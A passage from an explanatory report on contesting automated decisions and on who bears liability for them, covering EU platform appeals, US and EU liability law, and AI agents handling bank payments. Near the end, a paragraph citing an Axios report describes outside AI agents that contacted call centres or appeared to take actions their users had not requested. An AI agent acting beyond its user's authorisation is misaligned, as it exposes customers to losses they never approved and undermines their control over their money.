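| Higher income | €5,000 a year | €10,000 | 0.50 |
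| Older credit history | 2 years | 2.5 years | 0.80 |
| Less card debt | €2,000 | €1,600 | 1.25 |

Euros and years aren't directly comparable, so the distance measure divides each change by how much that variable typically differs among applicants. Wachter and colleagues recommended this kind of measure. By this measure, the higher income is the "smallest" change, although a nurse on a fixed salary might find it much easier to pay off €2,000 of debt. The bank could give her all three options or let her rule out the ones she can't manage.

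Some changes are impossible, such as undoing an old default or having attended a different college. Others may no longer be enough by the time the person has made them. If the applicant spends a year paying off her debt and the bank meanwhile raises its threshold to 96%, it will refuse her again. The bank could prevent this by promising to honour its advice for a fixed period, provided nothing else in her finances gets worse.

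A counterfactual is also based on the model's existing rules, whether or not they are sound. If a bank has recorded €2,000 of debt that an applicant doesn't owe, advice to repay €2,000 is useless unless she also sees the figure the bank used.

### Letting people test the software

Stewart proposes letting people run these tests themselves by changing the inputs and seeing whether the outcome changes. A graduate whom Earnest marked down could have changed only the name of the college and seen the score rise. But with a conventional counterfactual, the lender chooses which changes to mention and is unlikely to choose one that makes it look unfair.

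Stewart examined 168 legal disputes over automated decisions from 2012 to 2025. Among the resolved cases, complainants succeeded in 101 of the 109 where they had at least some evidence about the system, and in one of the 11 where they had none. These results do not establish that evidence caused the successes. Stewart coded all the cases alone and warns that people with strong claims may be more likely to obtain evidence. Some of the gap also comes from the coding, which counted complainants as having partial evidence if they could make a specific, testable claim about the software. Such complainants would tend to do better anyway.

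Open testing could let a thief try small variations on a payment until the fraud detector accepted one. Stewart would let only licensed representatives run the tests in high-risk areas. A lender could also limit how many tests each applicant runs, since a person contesting one refusal needs far fewer queries than someone trying to copy the model.

### Complaining to the platform

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to do more than lenders to explain their decisions and let people contest them. A platform that removes or demotes a post for breaking its rules must send the user its reasons and say whether it used automated means. The user then has at least six months to complain free of charge, and the platform can't leave the decision on the complaint to software alone. These requirements don't apply to ordinary engagement ranking, because a post that ranks low when the platform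 predicts few clicks hasn't broken a rule.

In the Act's first two years, people appealed 165 million decisions through platforms' own complaint systems, and platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). The rate was higher in the second half of 2025, when *DSA appeals*, an analysis of platforms' own reports, counts 17.7 million full or partial reversals among 45.3 million decided complaints, or 39.1%. TikTok, Meta and Google account for most of the total. The 39.1% rate excludes Google Search, which received 17.8 million complaints but did not disclose their outcomes.

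Many of these complaints contained no argument. In October 2025 the European Commission reached the preliminary view that Facebook and Instagram gave users no way to explain an appeal or attach evidence. A parent could not tell Meta, for example, that a doctor had asked for a photograph, so the reviewer had only the information the classifier had used. Meta has since promised to add a text box and let users attach up to three files (The Brussels Times, *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*, 2026). The Commission made the promise legally binding on 30 November 2026 and gave Meta four months to keep it.

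A text box where users can explain their appeal is easy to add, but Meta had run appeals without one for years. The box helps only if reviewers have time to read what people write.

### Taking the complaint elsewhere

Users in the EU can also take a dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. Users pay little or nothing, and the platform covers most of the cost. Nine such bodies existed by early 2026. Thomas Hughes, who runs one of them, calls the right to use them a "sleeping giant" (Hughes (2026), in *The DSA's Sleeping Giant is Waking Up*). They still handle far fewer disputes than the platforms' own complaint systems. Hughes's organisation received just over 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026, of which about 12,400 were eligible.

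The Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) divides that organisation's decisions into three groups:

| Outcome | Decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed the content and disagreed with the platform | 1,714 | 17% |
| Reviewed the content and agreed with the platform | 1,193 | 12% |
| Ruled for the user by default because the platform sent no content | 7,378 | 72% |

When the Appeals Centre could see the content, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time. Its default rulings, made without seeing the content, do not show whether the platform was right. Most of these rulings concerned suspended accounts, for which platforms rarely supplied the post that led to the suspension. The Appeals Centre received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about accounts, but by the end of March it had reviewed the relevant content in fewer than 150. It sided with the user in only 35% of those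 cases, which gives no reason to assume that most suspended users are innocent.

A user who wins may still see no change, because the platform has to engage in good faith but does not have to comply. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports on another body, User Rights, which tracks what platforms do after its recommendations. TikTok's final handling of the content matched User Rights' recommendation in nearly 90% of cases, compared with about 13% for Meta's platforms. TikTok users got what they had asked for in 69% of cases and Meta users in fewer than 7%. Some of the researchers work for User Rights and the others for a company that sells moderation software, so they have an interest in the system's growth, but that interest does not easily explain the gap between two platforms before the same body.

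A dispute body that often sides with users may attract more business, because users choose where to file and a platform that loses has to pay the body's fees. When a body publishes its decisions and the reasons for them, as User Rights does, outsiders can check for bias toward users.

The Appeals Centre cannot review some of the most serious mistakes, because it does not accept disputes about alleged child sexual abuse material. It could not have helped a parent in the position of the San Francisco father who lost his Google account. Such a parent can still go to court, but that costs far more.

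### Meta's Oversight Board

Unlike the EU's dispute bodies, the Oversight Board, which Meta set up in 2020, can make decisions on individual posts that Meta must carry out. It can also consider cases from anywhere in the world. But users had submitted more than a million appeals by the end of 2021, and the Board published only 20 decisions that year. Nearly all users who appeal can therefore benefit only if a decision in someone else's case leads Meta to change its rules.

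The Board therefore matters mostly for its recommendations, which Meta is free to reject. By December 2025 Meta had responded to 326 of them. It has implemented 75%, according to *Meta Oversight Board Marks Five Years, Will Review Account Decisions in 2026* (2025). That figure may exaggerate the Board's influence, because a clearer sentence in the rules counts as much as a change to the software. The Board also planned to start a trial of reviewing account decisions in 2026.

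A trust pays the Board's members, so Meta can't easily punish them over a ruling. But Meta funds the trust and decides whether to give it more money. The Board also depends on Meta for information, and in 2021 it complained that the company had not been fully forthcoming about cross-check.

The rate at which the Oversight Board overturns Meta doesn't measure how often Meta errs, because the Board picks difficult or important cases. Some of its rulings are summary decisions, which *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* describes as cases in which Meta reversed its decision after the Board chose the post. The user in such a case gets a remedy only because the Board happened to choose that post.

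### How many removals were wrong?

Appeal figures alone don't show how many of a platform's removals were wrong. Suppose a platform removes 1,000,000 posts, users appeal 50,000 of the removals, and the platform reverses 20,000. These figures would not support a claim by the platform that only 2% of its removals were wrong, or a critic's inference from the 40% success rate on appeal that 400,000 probably were.

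If the reversals were correct, at least 20,000 removals were wrong, which is 2% of the total. Nobody has re-examined the other 950,000 that users did not appeal. Even if the platform was right to reject the remaining 30,000 appeals, the true error rate could in principle be anywhere from 2% to 97%. It depends on how many people with a good case bothered to appeal:

| Share of wrongly removed posts that users appealed | Wrongful removals | Error rate |
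|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20,000 | 2% |
| 50% | 40,000 | 4% |
| 20% | 100,000 | 10% |
| 5% | 400,000 | 40% |

The number of wrongful removals in each row is 20,000 divided by the share appealed. The platform can't work out that share from its appeals, because they don't show how many unappealed removals were also wrong. YouTube's reinstatements in 2020 had the same limitation.

The platform could get a much better answer by taking a random sample of the removals that nobody appealed and reviewing them again. Suppose it examines 1,000 and finds that 50, or 5%, were wrong. The 95% margin of error is

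1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 1.4 percentage points.

The platform could then estimate that between about 34,000 and 61,000 of the 950,000 unappealed removals were wrong, in addition to the 20,000 it had already reversed. At ten minutes per post, the review would take about 167 hours, which a platform that removes a million posts can easily staff.

The reviewers should not see the first decision. They should ask some of the people who wrote the posts for an explanation, because a post can look like a violation without its context. The platform would also need separate samples for different languages and rules.

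Random sampling would also make the figures harder to manipulate, because the sample would not depend on whether anyone appealed. A platform that hides its appeal button will receive fewer appeals and reverse fewer decisions, which can look like an improvement.

### Who does the work of correcting the system?

Critics object that appeals make individuals responsible for finding a company's mistakes. If each of the 50,000 appeals in the example took 15 minutes, users spent 12,500 hours on them, 75 times as long as the random review would take. The burden is also uneven. The Appeals Centre considers posts in most EU languages but accepts forms in only seven. People who are busy, ill or unsure of their rights are the most likely to give up.

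An appeal can also succeed without fixing the underlying problem, as happened with the appeals over the Colombian cartoon. Stewart accepts that rights for individuals cannot replace broader reform.

Still, sampling cannot replace appeals, because the affected person often has information that nobody else does. The father knew why he had photographed his son, and the bank's customer knows that an unusual payment is for a car. Finding a 5% error rate in a sample also does not help people whose cases were wrongly decided but not sampled.

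Appeals would achieve more if firms treated each successful one as a report of a possible fault. If most appeals over one entry in a matching bank succeed, the platform can suspend the entry and restore every post the software removed because of it, including posts by people who never appealed. Similarly, a bank that finds a miscalculated fee in one refusal can recalculate the fees in all the others. Eder and colleagues suggest that platforms use outside rulings in this way to adjust thresholds and retrain moderators, but they note that some platforms have trouble tracing their own decisions from start to finish.

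Firms have little financial reason to look for people who have not complained, particularly if they would have to compensate them. Regulators could change that by requiring firms to publish how many decisions they reversed without an appeal. If a platform reversed 20,000 decisions on appeal and none on its own initiative, a regulator would have good reason to ask what it did with the information from those appeals.

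## Who pays when an automated system causes harm?

A successful appeal reverses a decision, but it doesn't repay what the person lost in the meantime. A family that lost its house because of Wells Fargo's fee error needs compensation, and so does a shopkeeper who falls behind on her rent while her bank's software blocks her payments. Public agencies won the payments in the Apple Card and Earnest loan cases, but they take up only a few cases. Other people have to sue, and the firm they sue usually holds most of the evidence.

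### What a claimant has to prove

In a negligence claim, the claimant must show that the firm owed her a duty of care, that it was at fault, that its fault caused her loss, and that the law compensates that kind of loss. If she sues over a defective product, she must prove a defect instead of fault. Automated systems can make each of these elements harder to prove.

Bank customers who sue for negligence often struggle first to show that the bank owed them a duty of care, because courts are reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses. In *Sheen v. Wells Fargo* (2022), a case unrelated to the fee error, the California Supreme Court ruled that a lender has no general duty to handle a request for easier mortgage terms carefully. The court left such disputes mainly to the mortgage contract, which few borrowers can negotiate.

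To prove fault, the claimant has to show what a careful firm would have done differently. This is fairly easy if recalculating a few refusals would have exposed the error, as at Wells Fargo. It is much harder if a neural network misjudges one applicant, because nobody may be able to identify a careless step behind that score. Her stronger argument would be that the bank tested the model carelessly, but she needs the bank's test records to make it.

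Causation can be disputed when several firms are involved. A bank, for example, can blame the developer's model, while the developer blames the bank's threshold. Some legal systems let a claimant recover all the damages from any one of the responsible firms and leave the firms to divide the cost among themselves. Many American states have restricted that rule, so a claimant may recover from each firm only its own share.

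The other problem, which Wells Fargo raised, is that the loss might have happened anyway. Suppose a bank wrongly refuses to modify 500 mortgages and all 500 borrowers lose their homes. With easier terms, 40% of them would have kept up their payments, but nothing in their files shows which ones. Civil courts usually ask whether the fault more likely than not caused the loss. There is only a 40% chance that any given borrower lost their home because of the error, so every claim fails and the bank pays nothing for the 200 losses it caused. If the figure were 60%, every claim would succeed, and the bank would pay for all 500 homes after causing the loss of 300. In medical cases, some American courts avoid both results by awarding a share of the loss equal to the chance of a better outcome that the doctor's mistake took away. Under that approach, the bank would pay 40% of each borrower's loss.

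Finally, some harms are too small or too vague to sue over. A court would not award damages to a person who cannot post for a few hours, or who feels slightly colder towards another party's voters.

### Negligence, defective products and broken statutes

A claimant can often choose between three kinds of claim:

| | Negligence | Strict product liability | Breach of a statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| What she must show | The firm was careless | The product was defective | The firm broke a specific rule |
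| Whom she can sue | Anyone whose carelessness caused the loss | The manufacturer and some others in the supply chain | Whoever the statute names, such as a lender |
| Main weakness for automated decisions | The firm holds the evidence of how it tested the system | It seldom covers purely financial loss | The rule may be narrow, cap damages or leave enforcement to an agency |

Strict liability works well for people physically injured by a machine, such as the patients who received radiation overdoses from the Therac-25. It is less strict than its name suggests when the complaint is about a product's design, because many American courts require the claimant to show that a safer design was available at a reasonable cost. That comes close to asking whether the manufacturer was careless.

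Statutes can help where negligence law does not. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, an applicant can sue a lender for discrimination or failing to give reasons, and can recover actual losses and legal costs. But the Act limits punitive damages to $10,000 for an individual. For a class action, the limit is $500,000 or 1% of the lender's net worth, whichever is lower. If a large bank mistreated 10,000 applicants, a class action could therefore win them at most $50 each in punitive damages.

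### What Section 230 protects

American law gives social media platforms a defence that banks lack. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 forbids courts to treat a platform as the publisher of content that someone else provided. A person defamed on Facebook can sue whoever wrote the post but not Facebook. The section also protects platforms when they remove material in good faith, so a user whose business page was removed by mistake will usually lose a lawsuit against the platform.

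This protection makes sense because a platform that was liable for the billions of items people post would probably remove anything that might lead to a lawsuit. But Congress wrote the section before platforms ranked feeds with machine learning, and courts disagree about whether it covers recommendations.

*Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) concerned a ten-year-old girl who died after copying a "blackout challenge" video that TikTok had recommended to her. The federal appeals court for the Third Circuit held that the recommendation was TikTok's own expression, so Section 230 did not bar her mother's claim. It relied on a Supreme Court decision from the same year that treated curated feeds as platforms' own speech when states tried to regulate them. The court suggested that it might have ruled differently if the girl had searched for the video herself.

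In *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), the Fourth Circuit reached the opposite result. The claimant's father, a pastor, was one of nine people a white supremacist murdered at a Charleston church in 2015. She argued that Facebook's algorithm had helped radicalise the killer. The court ruled that sorting and arranging other people's posts is part of publishing them, which Section 230 protects. It added that her claim would also have failed on causation, because she had not alleged enough to connect the killer's use of Facebook to the murders.

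The weak point in *Anderson* is that a recommendation can be both a platform's own expression and an act of publishing, as a newspaper editor's choice of letters is. *M.P.* has a different problem, since it would seem to protect a platform that knowingly recommended a deadly stunt to children. Hilbert describes a split among three appeals courts that the Supreme Court has yet to resolve.

### The trials over addictive design

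Lawyers for young users avoided part of this dispute by suing over the apps' design instead of the posts. In more than 10,000 lawsuits over five years, plaintiffs have accused Meta, YouTube, Snap and TikTok of making addictive products and aiming them at minors, according to Claims Journal's *YouTube Finalizing Multibillion-Dollar Settlement With Schools Over Social Media Addiction Claims* (2026). The features they blame include endless scrolling and videos that play automatically.

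In the first case to reach a jury, a young woman in Los Angeles said she had become addicted as a child. Judge Carolyn Kuhl had ruled that Section 230 protects decisions about publication but not about design, which let the woman sue over beauty filters, poor age checks and the pursuit of engagement. Kuhl had rejected strict product liability, so the case went ahead as a negligence claim. In March 2026 the jury awarded her $6 million from Meta and Google, including punitive damages.

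The woman's lawyers questioned Mark Zuckerberg, and the jurors did not find him credible, according to Law360's *How A Texas Pastor Beat Mark Zuckerberg In Landmark Trial*. Judge Kuhl refused to overturn the verdict in June, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). Meta and Google have both appealed, as ABC News reported in *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026), so a higher court may still reject Kuhl's distinction between design and publication.

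That distinction is hard to apply to a feed. In the parallel federal cases, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ruled in 2023 that Section 230 barred defect claims over endless feeds and engagement algorithms, but not claims over problems such as weak parental controls. She still let the claimants argue that the companies should have warned users about the risks.

A jury first awarded New Mexico $375 million after finding that Meta had hidden the extent of the mental health harm its apps caused, according to Law360's *Meta Owes Another $567M To Address Harm To NM Kids*. In August 2026, a judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million because its platforms were a public nuisance (Moon, 2026, *Court orders Meta to pay an additional $567 million in New Mexico*). Public nuisance concerns harm to the community as a whole, so the state did not have to trace a particular child's illness to a particular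 feature. Most of the money will pay for treatment for young people, and Meta must also change how young people use its platforms.

Deception may be even easier to prove, because a state can compare a company's statements with its internal documents. In October 2026, a judge ordered Meta to pay New Mexico $25 billion in a separate case after a jury found the company had misled users about privacy and content moderation (Associated Press, *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*, 2026).

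Most of the other large sums come from settlements. On 26 August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to end a trial against nearly every state, according to the Associated Press' *Meta reaches $18B settlement with states over teen social media addiction* (2026). News From The States' *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B* (2026) gives a slightly lower figure. Kovac's *Meta to pay $18 billion and make sweeping app changes* (2026) reports that Meta also agreed to a default limit of two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram for users under 18.

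Cobb (2026) asks in *Meta's $18 Billion Settlement* whether the settlement is a wake-up call or a cost of doing business. Meta took in about $200 billion in 2025, so the maximum payment is roughly a month's revenue. The time limit may matter more, because Meta earns money from the time people spend on its apps.

School districts have sued for the cost of counselling and other services. The first of these federal cases was due for trial in June 2026, but the four companies settled with Breathitt County in Kentucky for $27 million, more than $13,500 per student. In November YouTube agreed in principle to pay about $3 billion to school districts across the country if a majority of them sign on. A Tucson district's trial against Meta, TikTok and Snap is due to begin in February 2027.

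A settlement can also protect a company from future claims. In *Taken for a Googley Ride*, Boninger (2026) examined Google's settlement agreement with Breathitt County. The county received $2.01 million and in return gave up any claim, including claims about future harm, over its students' use of a long list of Google products. The list includes Google's AI products for schools, which were unrelated to the lawsuit. If other districts accept similar terms, Google will have less reason to make those products safe for their students. It is not yet known whether the $3 billion agreement contains such terms.

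### Europe's new product liability law

The EU has had strict liability for defective products since 1985 and updated its rules in 2024, as the European Commission's *Liability for defective products* explains. The new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. It covers products that firms put on the market after 9 December 2026, and the older rules still apply to earlier ones. Member states must write it into national law by that date. Germany's version takes effect the same day and also lets consumers claim for lost data, according to *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026).

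The directive addresses the problem of evidence. Suppose an app recommends a dangerous dose of insulin and the patient ends up in hospital. If he presents enough facts to make his claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the app was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the app obviously malfunctioned or broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. If the technology's complexity makes his case excessively difficult to prove, he may need to show only that a defect, or its link to his injury, is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

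The directive also helps with the problem of many hands. If the app's maker and the supplier of a faulty component are both liable, the patient can recover the full amount from either.

The directive provides compensation for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and the loss of personal data. Purely financial loss and discrimination do not by themselves give rise to a claim. A teenager made ill by an app's design might therefore be able to claim, but someone refused a mortgage because of a faulty credit model could not, even with clear proof of the defect and a much larger financial loss.

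She may have other options. The GDPR lets people claim compensation for damage caused by a breach of its rules, and national laws prohibit discrimination, but she must show that the lender broke one of those laws. A lender could give her a proper explanation and a genuine review, treat every group alike, and still refuse her because its model was bad.

### The AI directive that the EU abandoned

A second proposed law, the Commission's 2022 AI Liability Directive, might have narrowed this gap by making fault easier to prove in claims under national law. Courts could have ordered firms to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some circumstances, presumed that a firm's fault had led to the system's output. A refused borrower could have benefited in countries whose law compensates financial loss or discrimination, but she would still have had to establish that somebody was at fault.

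The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make the bloc more competitive. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the European Parliament argued about the decision in October 2026. Socialist and Green members called for new liability rules, while the centre-right's Arba Kokalari said that the AI Act already provided a full rulebook and that Europe needed less regulation.

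A Green member, Kim van Sparrentak, compared harmful AI to a phone charger that explodes, for which everyone expects the manufacturer to pay. This vivid comparison is a poor argument for bringing back the withdrawn directive, because the new product liability law already covers AI that injures people or damages property. The directive would have mattered most for other kinds of harm.

A bigger gap in Kokalari's argument is that the AI Act lets authorities fine firms but gives an injured person no right to damages, and the EU has postponed the Act's high-risk rules. Her side's argument about complexity is stronger, because a small developer would have had to follow the AI Act, the product liability law and a third set of rules whose effect varied with each country's law.

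### Can an applicant sue the software company?

Rejected job applicants in the United States are trying to hold Workday, a supplier of software for screening candidates, responsible for discrimination. Derek Mobley alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used the software, and that all of them turned him down. He and three other named applicants allege discrimination based on age, race, sex or disability.

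In July 2024 the federal court in San Francisco let Mobley sue Workday as an agent of the employers, meaning someone to whom they had delegated part of their hiring. As Strydom (2026) explains in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings*, the maker of a spreadsheet is not an agent of an employer who uses it to filter out everyone over 40, because the program plays no part in deciding whom to hire. Workday's tools allegedly rejected some candidates and recommended others, as a recruiter would. But if an employer chose the criteria itself, Workday is in the same position as the spreadsheet's maker.

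Hilbert says Workday was held liable, but the court has not decided whether the company discriminated against anyone. In May 2025 the court allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join a collective age claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to break up that group and to refuse a wider class action. It called itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). It also argued that two different companies had built the disputed features and that each customer decides which to switch on. If the judge accepts this, the problem of many hands could prevent the applicants from suing as a group. The class action hearing is due on 9 March 2027.

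The applicants have also struggled to get evidence. In 2026 the court refused to make Workday hand over its customers' data on applicants, because the data belongs to those employers and Workday may not freely access their accounts. The court also let Workday keep its bias tests of one tool secret, because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. The applicants may therefore have to seek records from hundreds of employers.

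Suing a supplier may be worth the trouble because a successful claim could lead it to fix a biased model for every employer that uses it, while a claim against one employer might change only that employer's settings. Workday, for example, says more than 11,500 organisations use its software.

### When it is cheaper to pay than to prevent

The prospect of paying damages can persuade a firm to prevent harm, but only if it expects to pay often enough. Suppose a bank's software will cause $10 million of harm unless the bank spends $2 million on better testing. Preventing the harm is worthwhile, but few customers will notice the error, fewer will sue, and some of those will fail to prove causation. If the bank therefore has only a 5% chance of paying the $10 million, its expected cost is $0.5 million. A bank that cares only about money will skip the tests, for an expected saving of $1.5 million.

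There are two ways to change the result:

| | Chance of paying | Damages | Expected cost | Does the bank buy the tests? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary damages | 5% | $10 million | $0.5 million | No |
| Damages multiplied by 5 | 5% | $50 million | $2.5 million | Yes |
| Damages multiplied by 20 | 5% | $200 million | $10 million | Yes |
| Ordinary damages, better evidence | 30% | $10 million | $3 million | Yes |

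The multiplier of 20 is 1 divided by the 5% chance of paying. It makes the bank's expected cost equal to the harm, so the bank will buy any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. A multiplier of 5 would be enough for these tests, but not for a $4 million precaution that was also worth buying. Since courts rarely know what each precaution would have cost, they would need the full multiplier to be sure that the bank buys every precaution worth buying.

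Hardly anyone knows the chance of having to pay damages either, so large multipliers are risky. If the chance were really 25%, multiplying damages by 20 would raise the bank's expected cost to $50 million, five times the harm. The bank might then stop lending to anyone whose finances were hard to assess. Huge awards would also encourage weak lawsuits and give a few claimants far more than they lost, although a court or legislature could direct the extra money to a public fund.

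The US Constitution also limits punitive damages. The Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that awards of ten or more times the compensation will seldom be constitutional. It allowed exceptions, such as when the injury is hard to detect, which could cover a hidden software error. Even then, the limits in the Equal Credit Opportunity Act would apply to a claim under that law.

Making the bank more likely to pay for the harm it causes avoids most of these difficulties. Adverse action notices, stored records of decisions and court-ordered disclosure make customers with good claims more likely to win, without requiring a court to guess a multiplier. They also help the bank defend itself against bad claims.

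Regulators can fine a firm without finding every victim or proving each person's loss, which makes fines useful when harm is spread across many people. Hilbert, for example, cites an estimate that discrimination cost Black and Latinx borrowers $765 million a year in extra interest. But a fine compensates no one unless the regulator also orders redress, and it deters little if firms expect the regulator to drop its cases. The CFPB's retreat has therefore probably made American lenders less likely to pay for the harm they cause.

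Insurance matters most when the firm at fault is small. A vendor with $5 million in assets cannot pay $10 million in damages, so compulsory insurance would give its victims a better chance of being paid. But an insured vendor has less to lose from its own mistakes. Insurers can offset this by charging more to vendors that test their systems poorly, or by refusing to cover them, but only if they can tell good testing from bad. Punitive damages would keep more of their deterrent effect, because some states, including California, do not let insurers cover them.

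## Who answers when an AI agent acts for a bank or its customer?

Courts and legislators mostly built liability law for cases in which a firm's decision harms a customer, but an AI agent can act for either the firm or the customer. If a bank's agent sends a customer's money to the wrong person, she has a good claim against the bank, but if her own agent does it, she probably bears the loss under US law.

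### From one decision to a series of actions

A credit model produces a score, and the bank decides beforehand how to use it. A customer who tells an agent to pay her roofer's deposit leaves far more for it to decide. The agent has to find the invoice in her email, read the amount and account number, log in to her bank and send the money. She has asked for a result without approving any of these steps.

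Each step depends on the ones before it. If the agent opens an old quote from a different roofer, it may copy the account number correctly and still pay the wrong person. Small error rates also add up. If errors are independent, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish a 20-step task without a mistake only about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰). A good agent corrects some of its errors, but that only helps if it does so before a step it can't undo. A bank can reconsider a refused loan, but an instant payment arrives within seconds, and the recipient may spend it.

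Lee Wan Sie, a Singaporean official responsible for AI governance, says in The Asian Banker's *How much authority should banks give AI agents?* that generative AI raised questions about what a system produces, while agents also raise the question of what someone has authorised the system to do.

### A $4,000 payment to the wrong roofer

Suppose a customer gives an agent her bank login. It misreads her instruction and sends $4,000 to the wrong roofer. Her main protection is Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic transfers from consumers' accounts. If the transfer counts as unauthorised and she reports it promptly, she will usually lose at most $50.

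A transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the customer starts it "without actual authority" and she gets no benefit from it, according to the definition quoted in Bankers Compliance's *Electronic Fund Transfers*. The payment to the wrong roofer seems to fit, but the definition excludes transfers by anyone the customer gave the "access device" for her account, unless she has told the bank that this person may no longer make transfers. An access device can be a card, a code or any "other means of access", so it almost certainly includes a login.

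A customer can't avoid liability for an AI agent's payment by showing that the agent went beyond her instructions. The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*, considers a customer who lets a relative or co-worker make transfers. If that person exceeds the authority she gave, she is "fully liable" until she notifies the bank. A customer using an AI agent can therefore stop its next payment but can't recover the first.

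She would probably bear the loss even if she argued that the exception covers only a "person" and software isn't one. The definition of an unauthorised transfer also requires a person other than the customer to have started it. If the agent is only a tool, she started the transfer herself. If the company running the agent is the person who started it, she gave that company her login. No court appears to have settled the point.

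The result depends heavily on who sent the money:

| Who sends the $4,000 | Likely position under Regulation E | Who probably bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| A thief who tricked her into revealing her login | Unauthorised | The bank, above a small amount |
| Her brother, who has her login and exceeds her instructions | Not unauthorised until she notifies the bank | The customer |
| An outside AI agent that has her login | Not unauthorised, by analogy with her brother | The customer |
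| A hacker who stole her login from the agent's developer | Unauthorised, since she never gave the hacker access | The bank, above a small amount |
| An employee of the bank | The customer has no liability | The bank |
| The bank's own AI agent | Unclear, but closest to the employee | The bank |

Some banks' terms conflict with the row on hackers. According to *AI Agent Liability* (Inteligencia, 2026), which draws on TechCrunch reporting, Citi's new terms make customers responsible for what hackers do after breaking into an outside agent. But the statute behind Regulation E bars contracts from waiving the rights it gives consumers, so Citi may be unable to enforce that term in full.

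### What each side would argue

The bank would argue that it received a valid login and followed the instruction it got. It also may see what an agent spent but not what the customer authorised, a problem panellists discussed at a banking conference in November, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026).

The agent's developer would probably rely on its terms of service, which may disclaim responsibility for mistakes and tell users to check the agent's work. It might also argue that her instruction was ambiguous, or that the bank should have questioned a large payment to someone she had never paid. She could sue the developer for negligence, but purely financial losses are usually hard to recover that way.

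The roofer who received the money has the weakest position. Someone paid by mistake generally has to give the money back, although he might have a defence if he spent it in good faith or she already owed him $4,000. In practice, she would have to find him and persuade him to return it, since suing could cost more than she lost.

### The agents that banks found in customers' accounts

In *Scoop*, an Axios report published in October, Mills (2026) reported that large American banks had detected outside agents working inside customers' accounts. Customers had usually given the agents their logins, which their banks' rules forbade. Some agents contacted call centres or appeared to take actions their users hadn't requested. Many banks can't reliably tell whether a user directed an agent's activity, and one executive said it was hard to tell an agent with permission from one that had broken in.

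Mills relied mostly on unnamed sources, and the banks have an interest in making outside agents sound dangerous. A Morgan Stanley spokesperson said the bank had not seen "rogue AI agents" on its platforms. Mills's report doesn't establish how many customers lost money, if any did.

Morgan Stanley began blocking AI agents, and Citi barred them from logging in or making transactions. Albu (2026) reports in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* that Bank of America restricted their access while it works out who is liable for the payments they authorise, and that it wants a person to approve any money leaving an account. JPMorgan is blocking agents until it has built its own protective tools. Most banks do allow, or plan to allow, read-only access, which lets an agent view an account without moving money.

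Since a bank can't recognise every agent that uses a customer's login, some banks have also changed their terms. According to The Korea Daily's *AI Banking Liability* (2026), from 24 November Wells Fargo treats a transaction that an agent makes with a customer's login as approved by the customer, even if the agent misread her instructions. The terms make an exception where consumer protection law requires one. They also free the bank from any separate duty to check whether an instruction is within the limits the customer set.

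PNC's chief executive, Bill Demchak, says developers should bear the losses. He compared technology companies to "children with a new toy" who are handling other people's money. But PNC's terms put the loss on the customer and don't require a developer to repay her.

Lawyers expect new AI agents to test the limits of consumer protection law and lead to lawsuits, according to Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*. PYMNTS reported in December that California is examining whether large banks are unfairly shifting losses to customers (*California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers*, 2026).

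### The case for letting agents in

Blocking agents protects banks' profits as well as customers' money. American checking accounts pay 0.1% interest on average, while an agent could move idle cash into accounts that pay between 3.3% and 5%. A household with $10,000 in checking earns $10 a year at the average rate and could earn $330 to $500 if the money were moved. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest. Paying 3% on those deposits would cost them about $47 billion a year, nearly half their combined earnings, according to figures from the investment firm Apollo that Albu reports.

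Customers can already move their money by hand, but many don't because it takes time and attention. An agent would remove that obstacle. With read-only access, it can find a better account, but the customer still has to do the work that kept her from switching.

Apollo's chief economist warned that banks use these low-interest deposits to fund loans, so losing them could affect the wider financial system. Regulators may need to plan for that, particularly if thousands of agents move money at once. But that risk is a poor reason to keep an individual customer in an account that pays almost nothing.

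The security argument is stronger, but it supports a narrower restriction. A bank has good reason to reject an agent that logs in with a customer's password, because the bank can't tell the agent from the customer or a thief. That reason doesn't apply to an agent that identifies itself and can do only what the customer has allowed.

### When the bank runs the agent

A firm that uses an agent to deal with its own customers can't easily avoid responsibility for what the software does. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia heard the case of a man who had asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after his grandmother died. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. Air Canada's policy did not allow applications after travel, and the airline refused to pay.

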